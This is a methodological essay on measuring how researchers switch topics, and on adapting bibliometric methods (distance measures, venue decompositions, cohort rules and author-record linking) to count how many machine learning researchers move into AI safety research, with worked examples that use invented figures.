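Distance measures are better for finding large changes. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, computed *J* from the first eight and last eight papers of 14,715 physicists, using 67 subject codes as topics. The number of physicists fell exponentially as *J* rose. Most had changed little, and very few had changed subject completely.

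To look for the reasons behind this pattern, Jia and colleagues also replaced each physicist's recorded subjects with randomly chosen ones. Most of the physicists then appeared to have made large changes, whereas real scientists mostly move to subjects near their own. If ML researchers do the same, most of those who move into safety will come from neighbouring topics such as robustness and language models. Definitions of safety differ on these topics, so the classification is likely to be least reliable for the most common moves.

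A large *J* doesn't show that anyone decided to change field. Jia and colleagues got a similar distribution from a model in which a scientist walks at random along a beach and picks up shells, which represent papers. Some of these simulated scientists end up far from where they began without heading anywhere in particular.

Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, found further evidence that large changes are gradual. They measured *J* between the two ends of a career and also between adjacent sets of eight papers, and the two measures had a correlation of over 0.99. They also divided each paper equally among its subject codes, so a paper with two codes counts as half a paper on each. A safety study could likewise count a paper on jailbreaking chatbots as half safety and half language processing, which would avoid forcing every borderline paper into one class.

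Comparing two sets of eight papers is a slow way to detect moves into a field that has grown so recently. Suppose someone stopped working on vision in 2024 and has written four safety papers since. Half of their last eight papers are still about vision, so *J* is only 0.29. Using smaller sets would show the change sooner, but a single unusual paper would affect the result more.

Yu and colleagues found no correlation between *J* and Zeng and colleagues' switching probability. The choice of measure even affects whether changing topics seems to help a career. Zeng and colleagues found that the most highly cited physicists switched less than average, while Yu and colleagues found that the physicists who had moved furthest were the most likely to have increased their citations.

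Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, measured frequency and distance together. They call a paper exploratory if it covers at least one area missing from the author's previous five papers. Then:

exploration propensity = exploratory papers / all papers

Their second measure, exploration distance, is the average distance between each paper's topics and the topics of the previous five papers. Two topics are close if they often appear in the same papers or alongside the same other topics. A move from adversarial images to chatbot jailbreaks would probably be short, while a move from medical scans to alignment theory would probably be long.

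The two measures had a correlation of 0.60 among physicists, so those who moved often also tended to move far. But about 14% were in the top half for frequency and the bottom half for distance. After adjusting for earlier success and other differences, Yang and colleagues estimated that this group's later papers got up to 19% more citations than those of physicists who moved rarely but far. They also showed that successful scientists are less likely to change areas, which may explain why some earlier studies found that switching goes with fewer citations.

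Looking back exactly five papers can strongly affect which papers count as exploratory. Sato publishes four vision papers a year, so the previous safety paper is always the fifth one back, and only the first of Sato's three safety papers is exploratory. If Sato published five vision papers a year, the previous safety paper would be the sixth one back, and all three would be exploratory. Yang and colleagues tried looking back over different numbers of papers, from one to 15, and a study of safety should do the same.

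Hill and colleagues (2025) measured the size of each "pivot" as one minus the cosine similarity between the journals that a new paper cites and the journals cited across all of its author's earlier work. They found that research had less impact the further scientists moved from their past work, which they called the "pivot penalty". The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the study's data and framework but questioned the use of journals instead of fields. This would be a serious problem in machine learning, where papers on almost any subject cite the same few conferences and arXiv. A researcher could move from image recognition to alignment and the measure would show almost no pivot.

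None of these measures works well at the start of a career. *Explore with caution* (2019) reports that physicists who first published in the 2000s stayed closer to their original subjects than older colleagues did, and suggests that young scientists follow their mentors' interests and change direction after the PhD. A student who writes three papers on a supervisor's topic and then takes a job in safety would count as an experienced researcher who switched under the first-paper test, even though the student may never have chosen the original topic.

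Some people change fields even earlier, when they apply to PhD programs. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who try to change discipline face a penalty in admissions. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline. Few applicants have much of a publication record, so a study based on papers would miss most of these changes.

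### When the topic moves instead of the author

An author can also seem to switch topics because the same line of research gets a new label. Suppose someone has spent ten years looking for inputs that make models fail. In 2019 the models were image classifiers, and by 2024 they were chatbots. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, the earlier work counts as reliability and the later work as safety. This researcher passes the first-paper test, and will pass the other three if all the later papers are about chatbots. It is debatable whether this is a change of field, since the question is the same but the methods may be quite different.

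Such cases are probably common, because much of AI research has shifted to language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 5 papers on large language models at ACL, a leading language conference, in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Across all the conferences in the study, the topic reached about 1,296 papers in 2025, the highest count for any topic in any year. Many of these researchers were presumably already working on established problems, such as translation or summarisation, and began to use a new kind of model.

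The contents of safety research have changed too. Silva and Oduro classified 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 as interpretability, but only 32.5% in 2025. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems behave, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 percentages are unstable because there were only 34 safety papers that year. The number of agent foundations papers rose from six to about eight, while the rest of the field grew many times larger. A researcher who worked on agent foundations throughout would have gone from a central part of safety research to a very small part of it without changing topic.

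Researchers may also adopt a new word for what they already do. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". Strictly, the term means research that makes a causal claim about how a model works. More loosely, it can mean any study of a model's internals, a particular research community, or the whole field of interpretability. The paper also explains why natural language processing researchers, who were studying interpretability before the separate mechanistic community formed, have come to embrace the term. A keyword search for "mechanistic" would date their move into interpretability from when they started using the word.

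"Alignment" has the same problem. The 2024 survey *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* describes the idea as changing and expanding. In work on language models, the term often refers to training them to follow instructions and keep to human values and safety limits. Someone who has always worked on getting models to follow instructions might therefore appear to move into alignment only because the vocabulary changed.

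Using one definition for every year removes some of these false switches, especially those caused by new words. It doesn't help with the researcher who went from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots, because the two are classified differently under that definition. Researchers could check for such cases by comparing the text of an author's first safety papers with the same author's earlier abstracts. If the texts are very similar but the labels differ, the author probably hasn't changed direction much. Words like "image" and "prompt" would make even closely related projects look different, so somebody should also read a sample of the papers.

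### Language researchers at machine learning conferences

A study of researchers who move into AI safety could borrow much of its design from Jurgens, who tested whether NLP researchers were leaving language conferences such as ACL for general ML ones such as NeurIPS and ICLR. Jurgens used 141,710 papers published at 23 conferences and journals between 2010 and 2026.

The first step was to identify the papers about NLP, whatever their venue. Google's Gemma 4 model classified each paper from its title and abstract. It was not shown the venue, which might have led it to label anything at ACL as NLP. It labelled 63,132 papers as NLP. Jurgens checked its labels on 402 papers, divided equally between language, general ML and broad AI venues. Overall precision was 0.92 and recall was 0.96. Precision was lowest at the general ML conferences, so the study probably overstates the number of NLP papers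 there somewhat.

Jurgens then selected a cohort of established NLP researchers:

| Requirement | Authors left |
|---|---|
| Any paper in the corpus | 320,775 |
| At least one paper in 2015–2020 | 50,552 |
| At least three NLP papers in 2015–2020, making up at least half of the author's output | 5,403 |
| At least one NLP paper in 2021–2026 | 4,181 |

For each author, Jurgens calculated the share of their papers at each kind of venue in 2015–2020 and in 2021–2026, and subtracted one from the other. Averaging these differences gives every author equal weight, however much they publish. Because the same authors are in both periods, the growth of ML conferences can't produce the result merely by bringing in new people.

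| Venue | Average change in share (points) |
|---|---|
| Main tracks of language conferences | −19.2 |
| Findings | +14.8 |
| Language workshops and resource conferences | −5.0 |
| Language journals | +0.4 |
| All language venues together | −9.0 |
| General ML venues | +8.6 |
| Broad AI conferences | −4.6 |

Most of the 19.2-point fall at the main tracks reflects a reorganisation. In 2020 the language conferences introduced Findings, a tier for sound papers that don't get into the main programme. Language venues as a whole lost 9.0 points, and even that may be an overestimate. The last three rows cover every venue in the study, so their changes should sum to zero, but they sum to −4.9. This could happen if the calculation gave some authors without papers in the later period a share of zero at every venue. If the changes in the other two rows are right, language venues lost only about 4 points.

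The gain at general ML venues is more convincing. Jurgens repeated the analysis with the dividing year anywhere from 2017 to 2022, and the gain grew steadily from 1.7 to 9.0 points. Junior and senior researchers moved to a similar extent. Among new authors with at least three first-author NLP papers, the share whose first three appeared mostly at general ML venues rose from 5% for those who started in 2019 to 21% for 2024. One possible incentive is that papers at these venues got an estimated 75% to 118% more citations than similar papers at language venues.

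Authors could have ended up at ML conferences because they had taken up topics that belong there, or because they had started sending the same kind of work to different places. To separate the two, Jurgens used an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method that economists developed to explain gaps in pay. Let *w* be the share of the cohort's papers on a topic, and *s* the share of papers on that topic that appear at a given kind of venue. The change in the venue's overall share is then

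Δ*S* = Σ Δ*w* · *s*(before) + Σ *w*(before) · Δ*s* + Σ Δ*w* · Δ*s*

where each sum runs over all topics. Jurgens calls the first term composition, because it comes from a different mix of topics. The second, convention, comes from publishing the same topics in different places. The third is an interaction between the two.

Suppose there are just two topics, with these invented figures:

| | Share of papers, before | Share of papers, after | Sent to ML venues, before | Sent to ML venues, after |
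|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 20% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Translation | 80% | 40% | 5% | 10% |

ML venues had 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% of the papers before, and 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28% after, a rise of 18 points.

- **Composition:** 0.4 × 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 10 points
- **Convention:** 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 points
- **Interaction:** 0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 2 points

The interaction depends on both changes, so it can't naturally be assigned to either. Jurgens averaged two calculations, one with the earlier period as the reference and one with the later. In the example, this splits the interaction evenly and gives 11 points for composition and 7 for convention.

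Convention accounted for 58% of the gain at general ML venues when the topics were OpenAlex's subfields. These subfields are very coarse, and about 74% of the papers fell into one called "Artificial Intelligence". Jurgens also grouped the papers into 50 clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. With these clusters, convention accounted for 5.8 points of an 11.9-point gain, slightly less than half, and composition for 6.1. Jurgens nonetheless concludes that convention largely explains the gain.

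A comparison of individual authors also depended on how topics were defined. Jurgens compared "migrators", whose share of papers at language venues had fallen by at least 10 percentage points, with "stayers", whose share had changed by no more than 5. With OpenAlex's subfields, the typical cosine similarity between an author's earlier and later topics was about 0.95 in both groups. With the 50 clusters, migrators had changed topic significantly more than stayers. A study of safety that used coarse subfields would have the same problem, because alignment and image recognition could easily both count as "Artificial Intelligence".

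Jurgens's main results therefore measure changes of venue rather than topic. A translation researcher who starts publishing at ICLR is counted as migrating even if the research stays the same, but a move from translation to safety isn't counted if the researcher keeps publishing at ACL.

### Adapting the design to safety

A study of moves into safety would measure the share of each author's papers that are about safety. It would include only people with at least three ML papers and no safety papers in the earlier period. One model would label the papers from both periods, using the same written definition and without seeing the venue. People would then check enough of its labels to estimate precision and recall.

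The periods would also have to change. Jurgens split the data at 2020, when the first large language models were arriving, but safety papers became common only in 2024. Comparing 2018–2022 with 2024–2026 would work better, and would include people who entered ML in 2021 or 2022, whom a 2020 cutoff would exclude.

Everyone in this cohort starts with no safety papers, so their share of safety papers can only rise. An occasional safety paper or a classifier mistake would look like movement into the field. To see how much of the rise is real, one could run the same analysis on an earlier pair of periods, or on a topic of similar size that didn't grow. Counting only papers on which the person is first or last author, as Jurgens did in a second version of the analysis, would remove many people who only helped with somebody else's project.

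The decomposition, applied to groups of authors instead of topics, could then help show where the growth in safety research comes from. Suppose established researchers once wrote 70% of ML papers and new researchers wrote 30%, and 1% of each group's papers were about safety. Now each group writes half of the papers, and safety makes up 5% of the established researchers' papers and 9% of the new researchers'. Safety has therefore grown from 1% to 7% of all papers. With the same averaging as before, 2.4 of those 6 percentage points come from established researchers doing more safety work, 3.2 from new researchers doing more, and 0.4 from new researchers writing a larger share of all papers.

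Some researchers who count as established in the later period were new in the earlier one and may have worked on safety from the beginning, so these invented figures don't show that established researchers moved into safety from other topics. The decomposition needs to be paired with the cohort analysis, which follows the same individuals.

Studies need to take special care with people who stop publishing. Jurgens's last requirement, meant to remove authors who had left research, cut 1,222 of the 5,403, or 23%. Some of them may have kept publishing on other subjects, and a similar rule in a safety study would exclude the people whose subjects had changed most.

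Take 1,000 established vision researchers, again with made-up numbers. Ten years later, 200 have stopped publishing, 700 still publish only on vision, 60 devote a fifth of their papers to safety, and 40 work on nothing else. The results depend on who stays in the cohort:

| Authors kept | Number | Wrote a safety paper | Average rise in safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with a share of zero for those who stopped | 1,000 | 10% | 5.2 points |
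| Anyone who still publishes | 800 | 12.5% | 6.5 points |
| Anyone who still publishes on vision | 760 | 7.9% | 1.6 points |

Either of the first two rows could be right, depending on whether the aim is to describe all the researchers who might have moved into safety or only those who remained in research. The last row is misleading because it leaves out all 40 people who moved completely, which reduces the average rise by three-quarters. Requiring a later safety paper would be even worse, because the cohort would then include only people who had moved into safety.

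Keeping everyone in the sample still misses researchers who move into safety but don't publish their work. If 20 of the 200 who disappeared had joined company safety teams that publish nothing, the true share who moved would be 12%, and no rule applied to publication records could identify those 20. OpenReview profiles or staff pages might identify some.

Any study that requires a long publication record also has survivorship bias, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge of theirs. They included only physicists with at least 16 papers, which left out people who tried a new area and failed to publish enough. A study that looked only at ML researchers with several safety papers would likewise miss those who tried to move into safety and gave up, and would make the move look easier than it is.

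## Converts, new researchers and researchers trained in safety

A safety author who isn't a convert may not have trained in the field either. For example, a student in a robotics group might write a first paper on jailbreaks after reading about them, without ever having had a supervisor who works on safety. That student is new to research but has no training in safety. There will probably be more authors like this as the subject becomes more popular.

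### Publication history and training

A convert has earlier papers on other ML topics, while a new researcher has no earlier papers. A safety-trained researcher learned to do research in a safety group or programme, whatever their first paper was about. Because this last label depends on training rather than publications, a safety-trained researcher can also be a convert or a new researcher.

The table shows how 100 invented safety authors might divide.

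| Earlier papers | Trained in safety | Trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| On other ML topics | 15 (convert and safety-trained) | 35 (convert) |
| None | 15 (new and safety-trained) | 25 (new) |
| Only outside ML | 5 (safety-trained) | 5 (none of the three) |

Splitting these 100 people into converts and insiders would give 50 of each, but only 20 of those labelled insiders trained in safety. Counting each person under every label that fits gives 50 converts, 40 new researchers and 35 safety-trained researchers. These add up to 125 because some people have more than one label, although five have none.

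A study therefore needs rules for people who fit more than one group if the shares are to add up to 100%. A reasonable rule for people who are both converts and safety-trained is to count them as converts if they had published at least three papers on other ML topics before their safety training began, and as safety-trained otherwise. This separates established researchers who use a few months in a safety programme to change field from students who may have one earlier paper but are still learning to do research. The number three is arbitrary, so it would be worth trying one and five as well.

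Researchers who are both new and safety-trained should count as safety-trained. Anyone deciding whether to fund more training will want to know how many authors it has produced, and labelling these researchers as new would leave them out of that count. People from outside ML who had no safety training need a separate row.

If five of the 15 safety-trained converts had three papers before their training, these rules give 40 converts, 30 safety-trained researchers, 25 new researchers and 5 people from outside ML. It would also help to report how many of the converts who trained elsewhere had only one or two earlier papers, since some may be students who had barely started.

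### Four hard cases

A doctoral student might join a safety group but write their first paper, on image recognition, with a friend in another lab. Under the rules above, the student is safety-trained, but someone looking only at publications would see a vision paper followed by safety papers and call the student a convert.

Applying the rules requires knowing where each researcher trained, which is hard to find out. Jurgens faced this problem when studying where new NLP researchers publish, and calls identifying them "itself a measurement choice". One of Jurgens's cohorts contained 3,568 people with at least three first-author NLP papers. The other contained 1,228 people who met the same requirement and whose doctoral start year appeared on OpenReview, ORCID or dblp. Jurgens could calculate what share of a supervisor's papers had been on NLP in the five years before the student started for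 only 374 of the 1,228 (31%), because the student's OpenReview profile had to name the supervisor.

Supervisors seem to matter a good deal to where students first publish. When all of a supervisor's recent papers were on NLP, the odds that most of a student's first three papers appeared at language venues were about four times as high as when none were. This gives some support to treating researchers trained in safety as a separate category, though it measures where students publish rather than what they work on.

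A safety study could borrow the five-year window and count a student's group as a safety group if at least half of the supervisor's papers in the five years before the student joined were about safety. The window is useful when the supervisor has also changed topic. Suppose a vision professor and a student who joined in 2022 write their first safety paper together in 2024. By 2026 the group may look like a safety group, but it wasn't one when the student joined. Missing data are a bigger problem. If a study could identify only 31% of supervisors, it would misclassify most students from safety groups as converts or new researchers.

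Fellowships are harder to classify than doctorates because they take people at different career stages. In the MATS programme, people entering AI safety do research with a mentor for 12 weeks, and about three-quarters then continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS (2026) describes its ideal applicant as someone with previous research experience, generally at postgraduate level but not necessarily in ML. According to MATS's advice to applicants, its fellows range from undergraduates to senior industry researchers.

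The 63 MATS fellows in the winter of 2023–24 had mixed backgrounds; 28% had a PhD or were studying for one, and 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college. One fellow would otherwise have been working as an ML research engineer, in a job that included publishing papers. But at the end of the programme, over 60% of fellows said their publication record was an obstacle to a career in alignment, which suggests that many had published little.

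A fellow who arrives with ten papers on reinforcement learning is therefore a convert, and one who arrives with only one is safety-trained. Some real cases are less clear. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by someone who got an offer after writing a first-author paper on automated planning (working out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal) and two mathematics papers, one not yet released. At most one of these is an ML paper, so this person would count as safety-trained after accepting the offer. A study that counted papers on any subject might find three and classify the same person as a convert.

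A professor who has published on optimisation for twenty years may have students who start writing about safety. The professor is the last author of their papers, as heads of ML groups often are, and never the first. If we count the professor as a safety author at all, they are clearly a convert. A study of first authors would leave out all such professors, while a study of last authors would include many of them. It would be best to report first and last authors separately, because it is probably common for a convert to supervise a safety-trained student.

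A physicist whose first ML paper is about interpretability isn't a convert, because they have no earlier ML papers, and isn't new to research either. Physicists who went through MATS count as safety-trained, and MATS says that many of its successful fellows have a background in fields such as mathematics and physics. Other physicists belong in the row for people from outside ML. If the database covers only computer science, it will lack their physics papers, and they will look like new researchers.

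The number of people in this row may be growing. Li and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2024, the number of people who arrived in arXiv's computer science section with publications only in other fields grew about three times as fast as the number who arrived with computer science publications. Nearly three-quarters of those from other fields came from engineering or from the life sciences and medicine, so the growth isn't evidence of a large influx of physicists.

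### The influx into language model research

The closest precedent for measuring these groups in safety is *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023), which studied who began writing about large language models (LLMs). It started with the 418,000 computer science and statistics papers posted to arXiv between January 2018 and early September 2023. Its figures are dated because they include only the first months after ChatGPT's release, but its method could be applied to safety.

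They selected papers whose title or abstract contained "language model", "foundation model" or the name of one of ten models, including older ones such as BERT. This gave 16,979 papers. One of the researchers read a random sample of 169 and judged 153 (91%) definitely relevant, 15 somewhat relevant and one irrelevant. Precision was good, but recall is unknown.

An author counted as "new" if they had not previously co-authored an arXiv paper listed under Computation and Language, the category for NLP. These authors were new to NLP but not necessarily to research. Their share of first authors rose from 41% in 2022 to 49.5% in 2023, and their share of last authors rose from 29% to 38.6%.

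They then looked at what the new first authors of 2023 had published before. Of these 2,746 people, 1,570 (57%) had at least one earlier paper in another field. Adding the 2,796 first authors who did have an earlier NLP paper gives a rough split of everyone:

| Earlier arXiv papers | First authors in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one on NLP | 2,796 | 50.5% |
| Some, but none on NLP | 1,570 | 28.3% |
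| None | 1,176 | 21.2% |

The 28% are the closest group here to converts. Together they had written 9,476 papers before 2023, an average of six each, so they can't all have been beginners. About half of those papers were in computer vision or machine learning. They had also published relatively more on software engineering, robotics and security than the experienced NLP authors had.

New authors often applied language models to subjects outside NLP. Computer vision accounted for 15.2% of new authors' LLM papers, compared with 8.5% of experienced authors' LLM papers. Experienced authors wrote relatively more on interpretability and evaluation. If safety is similar, converts may be common in some areas and rare in others, so an overall share could be misleading.

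The 28% and 21% are rough, partly because Movva and colleagues matched people by their names as entered on arXiv, which splits some people's records and merges others. They accepted these errors because they mainly wanted to compare 2023 with 2022, and similar errors would affect both years. But the errors can still distort the shares themselves.

Some of the 21% must also have published outside arXiv, as most of the people in Li and colleagues' study had. The true share of new researchers is therefore probably lower, and the share of converts higher.

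A single earlier paper is enough to move someone from one row to another. A student with one vision paper counts the same as a vision professor. A vision researcher who once co-wrote a paper on image captions that was cross-listed under Computation and Language counts as an experienced NLP author, and so isn't among the 28%.

The table also doesn't show which field researchers trained in. Some of the 50.5% did their doctorates in NLP groups, while others had moved into NLP from other fields a few years earlier. The 28% includes only authors who had published in other fields but had no NLP paper before 2023, so it is lower than the share who had ever moved into NLP.

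Finally, the split depends on treating NLP as the field that people enter. Movva and colleagues also found that 66% of first authors in 2023 had no earlier LLM paper. About 21% had no earlier papers at all, so roughly 45% had published before but not on LLMs. Treating LLMs as the field instead raises the converts' share from 28% to about 45%, mostly by adding NLP researchers who had just taken up language models.

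Movva and colleagues preferred to look for earlier NLP papers rather than earlier LLM papers because LLM research, as they defined it, only began in 2018. Authors in 2021 had had three years to publish an earlier LLM paper and authors in 2023 had had five, so comparing the two groups this way would partly measure the age of the field.

### The age of the field

AI safety has this problem too. The conference tracker described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists only nine safety papers from 2019, and 114 from 2019 to 2022. If those 114 papers had five authors each and nobody worked on more than one, 570 people would have published a safety paper at the tracker's three conferences by the end of 2022.

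Almost anyone who was established in ML before 2019 and now writes about safety will count as a convert. There were exceptions, since some people were already writing about alignment in preprints and on forums. But a researcher interested in safety who started publishing in 2012 very probably has papers on something else, because hardly anyone was publishing on safety then, while an equally interested researcher who started in 2024 could easily have begun with it. Opportunities to train in safety were also scarce. MATS, for example, has supported researchers only since late 2021.

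As the field gets older, more people will have had the chance to start their careers in it, so the converts' share will tend to fall even if ML researchers keep switching at the same rate. Suppose, for example, that 200 established ML researchers move into safety in every five-year period, that every two people in the field at the start of a period train one newcomer during it, and that nobody leaves.

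| Arrival cohort | Converts | Safety-trained | Converts' share of arrivals | Converts' share of the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Years 6–10 | 200 | 100 | 67% | 80% |
| Years 11–15 | 200 | 250 | 44% | 63% |
| Years 16–20 | 200 | 475 | 30% | 49% |

Exactly as many ML researchers switched to safety in the last period as in the first, although the last column alone might suggest that they were losing interest. If there were 40,000 established ML researchers throughout, the switching rate was 5 per 1,000 in every period. This rate, rather than the converts' share, is the right measure of whether persuading ML researchers to work on safety has become harder.

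The converts' share may not fall steadily, because a rush of interest from outside can keep it high or push it back up. The number of safety papers in the tracker rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, probably much faster than safety groups could train people. Outside interest seems to have had a similar effect in language model research. The percentage of LLM first authors who were new to NLP was high in 2018, when models such as BERT appeared, then fell and levelled off until 2022 before jumping in 2023. That percentage includes people new to research, so it isn't a direct measure of converts.

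The field's age should affect last authors more than first authors. Heads of research groups have usually been publishing for a long time, and most of those who now supervise safety papers must have built their reputations before the field had many papers. Their students may be converts, new researchers or researchers trained in safety. We should therefore expect a high share of converts among last authors in any young field, even one that trains its own students well.

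Movva and colleagues avoided the age problem by using an older field, NLP, as their baseline. The nearest equivalent for safety is the broad definition, since people were publishing on robustness well before 2019. But, like Leech's de facto definition, it would miss moves from robustness to alignment.

A better study would compare people who started at about the same time. Among those who published their first ML paper in 2022 or 2023, for example, it could count how many began in safety and how many moved into it later. All of them could have chosen safety from the start, so older researchers who never had that option wouldn't distort the comparison. The records would have to go back far enough to show when people started. In a dataset that begins in 2019, like the tracker's, a veteran whose first paper in it dates from 2022 would look like a newcomer.

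Recent cohorts have also had little time to switch. Someone who started in 2023 with a paper on robotics may move into safety in 2030, so the converts' share of this cohort will probably start low and rise later. Comparing cohorts at the same career age, such as three years after the first paper, would avoid mistaking this delay for a decline in switching.

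## Linking author records and dividing credit for papers

Comparing authors at the same career age only works if each record begins with the author's real first paper, and databases often get this wrong. Errors in author disambiguation (deciding which papers belong to the same person) create false converts when they merge two people's records and hide real converts when they split one person's record.

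### How often databases merge and split people

Tests of disambiguation are usually based on pairs of papers. Pairwise precision is the share of pairs credited to one person that are actually by one person. Pairwise recall is the share of pairs by one person that the database credits to one person. Merging different people's records lowers precision, and splitting one person's record lowers recall.

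Dana Kim's ten papers form 45 pairs. If a database puts papers 1–6 in one record and papers 7–10 in another, it keeps 15 + 6 = 21 of them. Precision is 100% and recall is 47%, but neither record shows Kim's move into safety, so the count misses a convert. If only paper 10 is split off, recall is 80%. The main record still shows a move into safety in 2023, and the only error is one extra new researcher. The count of converts therefore depends on where the split falls, which precision and recall don't measure.

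In *Evaluating Author Name Disambiguation for Digital Libraries*, Jinseok Kim (2018) tested dblp's records from 2017 against several sets of authors whose identities were known. Precision was 0.85 where different people shared a name, but fell to 0.52 on a harder set of people with identical full names. Recall was 0.92 where one person had published under several names, which happens when people marry or use a middle initial only some of the time.

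When dblp's staff suspect that a record mixes two people, they check whether its co-authors fall into groups that never publish together. This is sensible, but one person who changes both field and collaborators can produce the same pattern.

Common names make merging much more likely, especially Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 100 most common surnames cover about 87% of China's population. Converting the authors' names on 65,241 Chinese physics papers from characters to Pinyin, the standard romanisation, reduced 81,177 distinct names to 68,601. The paper's own matching method did about equally well on both versions, but it was checked on only 80 pairs of names. The method treats two records with the same name as one person if they share a co-author or an institution, have very similar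 content, or cite each other. A shared institution is weak evidence for the most common names. dblp's *Wei Wang* page numbers people of that name up to 369, and five of them are at Tsinghua University.

Methods for linking author records differ in whether they tend to merge different people or split one person into several records. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) found that a large portion of the people misidentified by matching on initials, which tends to merge different people, had Asian names. The algorithm behind *The many faces of mobility* (2018) tended to split East Asian authors instead. It also used affiliations to match papers, so the study probably missed some moves between institutions. OpenAlex uses research topics, so it could miss moves between topics in the same way.

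OpenAlex makes both errors on a large scale. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that staff had recently split about 3.2 million profiles with conflicting ORCIDs and planned to merge wrongly split profiles next. Two studies of the same safety papers could therefore find different numbers of converts just because they used copies of OpenAlex downloaded at different times. Errors remained after the splits. In May 2026, *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026) reported a profile that seemed to combine a paper's author with a biomedical researcher.

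Splits are harder to see, but a last authorship very early in someone's record can be a warning sign. Zhou and Sun (2024), in *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition*, studied 5.8 million biomedical researchers in OpenAlex who had been last author at least once. In biomedicine the last author usually runs the group, yet 62% of these people were last authors in the same year as their first recorded paper. Among those who became last authors within five years, the figure was about 40% for people with an ORCID and 70% for people without one. Many of these records are probably fragments of senior researchers' records. The 40% may reflect linking errors that persist even with an ORCID, or people who really do start as last authors.

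The pattern was slightly more common among women in the older data. Name changes at marriage could explain this, though Zhou and Sun do not determine the cause.

A safety study could use the same check. If many of its "new researchers" first appear as the last author of a safety paper, the study has probably failed to link them to their earlier papers, and a good number of them will have moved into safety from other research.

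Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, argue that merging two people's records is usually a worse error than splitting one person's, because it is harder to correct later. That is reasonable for a library catalogue, but splitting is at least as serious in a study of researchers who move into AI safety. A merged record often contains clues to the error, such as two employers at once, whereas a split record that begins with a safety paper looks normal.

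The effect on the result is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the true share of converts among safety authors, *s* the fraction of converts who lose their earlier papers through splitting, and *m* the fraction of other safety authors who gain an ML past through merging. Then

observed share = *c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)*m*

If *c* is 50%, *s* is 10% and *m* is 5%, the observed share is 47.5%. This is nearly right, although 75 of every 1,000 authors are in the wrong group. For authors with very common names, *m* might be 30%, and the observed share would then be 60%. Someone who checked a few hundred safety authors against their CVs could estimate *s* and *m* and correct the result:

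*c* = (observed share − *m*) / (1 − *s* − *m*)

### Where the growth in computer science papers came from

The most thorough recent attempt to link authors' records is by Li and colleagues, who studied computer science as a whole rather than safety. They asked whether the surge in new papers came from more authors or from more productive ones. Their data for 2010–2025 include 852,481 arXiv papers by 787,999 authors, about 5.1 million formal publications in dblp, and submissions to the ICLR conference.

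They relied on an accounting identity. Under fractional counting, every paper provides one unit of credit in total, so

*P* = *A* × *Q*

where *P* is the number of papers, *A* is the number of authors who published that year, and *Q* is their average fractional output. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

growth in log *P* = growth in log *A* + growth in log *Q*

Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, growth in the number of authors accounted for 106.5% of the growth in arXiv's computer science papers. The share exceeds 100% because average output per author, with credit for each paper split among its authors, fell from 0.58 to 0.50 papers a year. The average author appeared on 2.36 papers a year, up from 1.54, but the average team grew faster, from 2.64 people to 4.75.

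The other sources also show that the growth in papers came from growth in the number of authors. ICLR submissions grew 23.9-fold from 2017 to 2025, while the number of people submitting grew 25-fold. In dblp, author growth accounted for 134% of the growth in papers between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) found the same pattern before the recent surge. After ChatGPT's release, from 2022 to 2025, author growth still accounted for 98.9% of arXiv's growth under fractional counting, or 91.1% if each paper is credited only to its first author.

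Splitting one person into several author records raises *A* and lowers *Q* by the same factor. The identity therefore holds however bad the records are, so it is no evidence that they are linked correctly.

Li and colleagues also sorted arXiv's computer science authors by when they published. New entrants had their first arXiv computer science paper after 2021 and published there in 2025. Returning authors had started before 2021, published nothing there in 2021, and were back in 2025. Continuing authors published in both years, and inactive authors only in 2021. Multiplying the number of authors in each group by their average output gives approximate numbers of papers:

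| Group | Authors | Papers in 2021 | Papers in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entrants | 203,928 | – | 66,900 | +66,900 |
| Returning | 36,574 | – | 18,000 | +18,000 |
| Continuing | 68,081 | 47,600 | 67,300 | +19,700 |
| Inactive in 2025 | 87,539 | 29,900 | – | −29,900 |

More than half of the authors from 2021 had no paper there in 2025. New entrants were two-thirds of the authors in 2025 but wrote only 44% of the papers, about the same share as the much smaller group of continuing authors. A headcount of safety authors could likewise overstate how much new entrants contribute to the field's output.

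"New" here means new to arXiv's computer science section, and most entrants had published somewhere before. From 2010 to 2024, the annual number of entrants with earlier computer science papers grew 6.9-fold, while the number with no earlier record grew 20.9-fold. Beginners may therefore make up a growing share of entrants, although some people with no earlier record will have published work that the databases lack.

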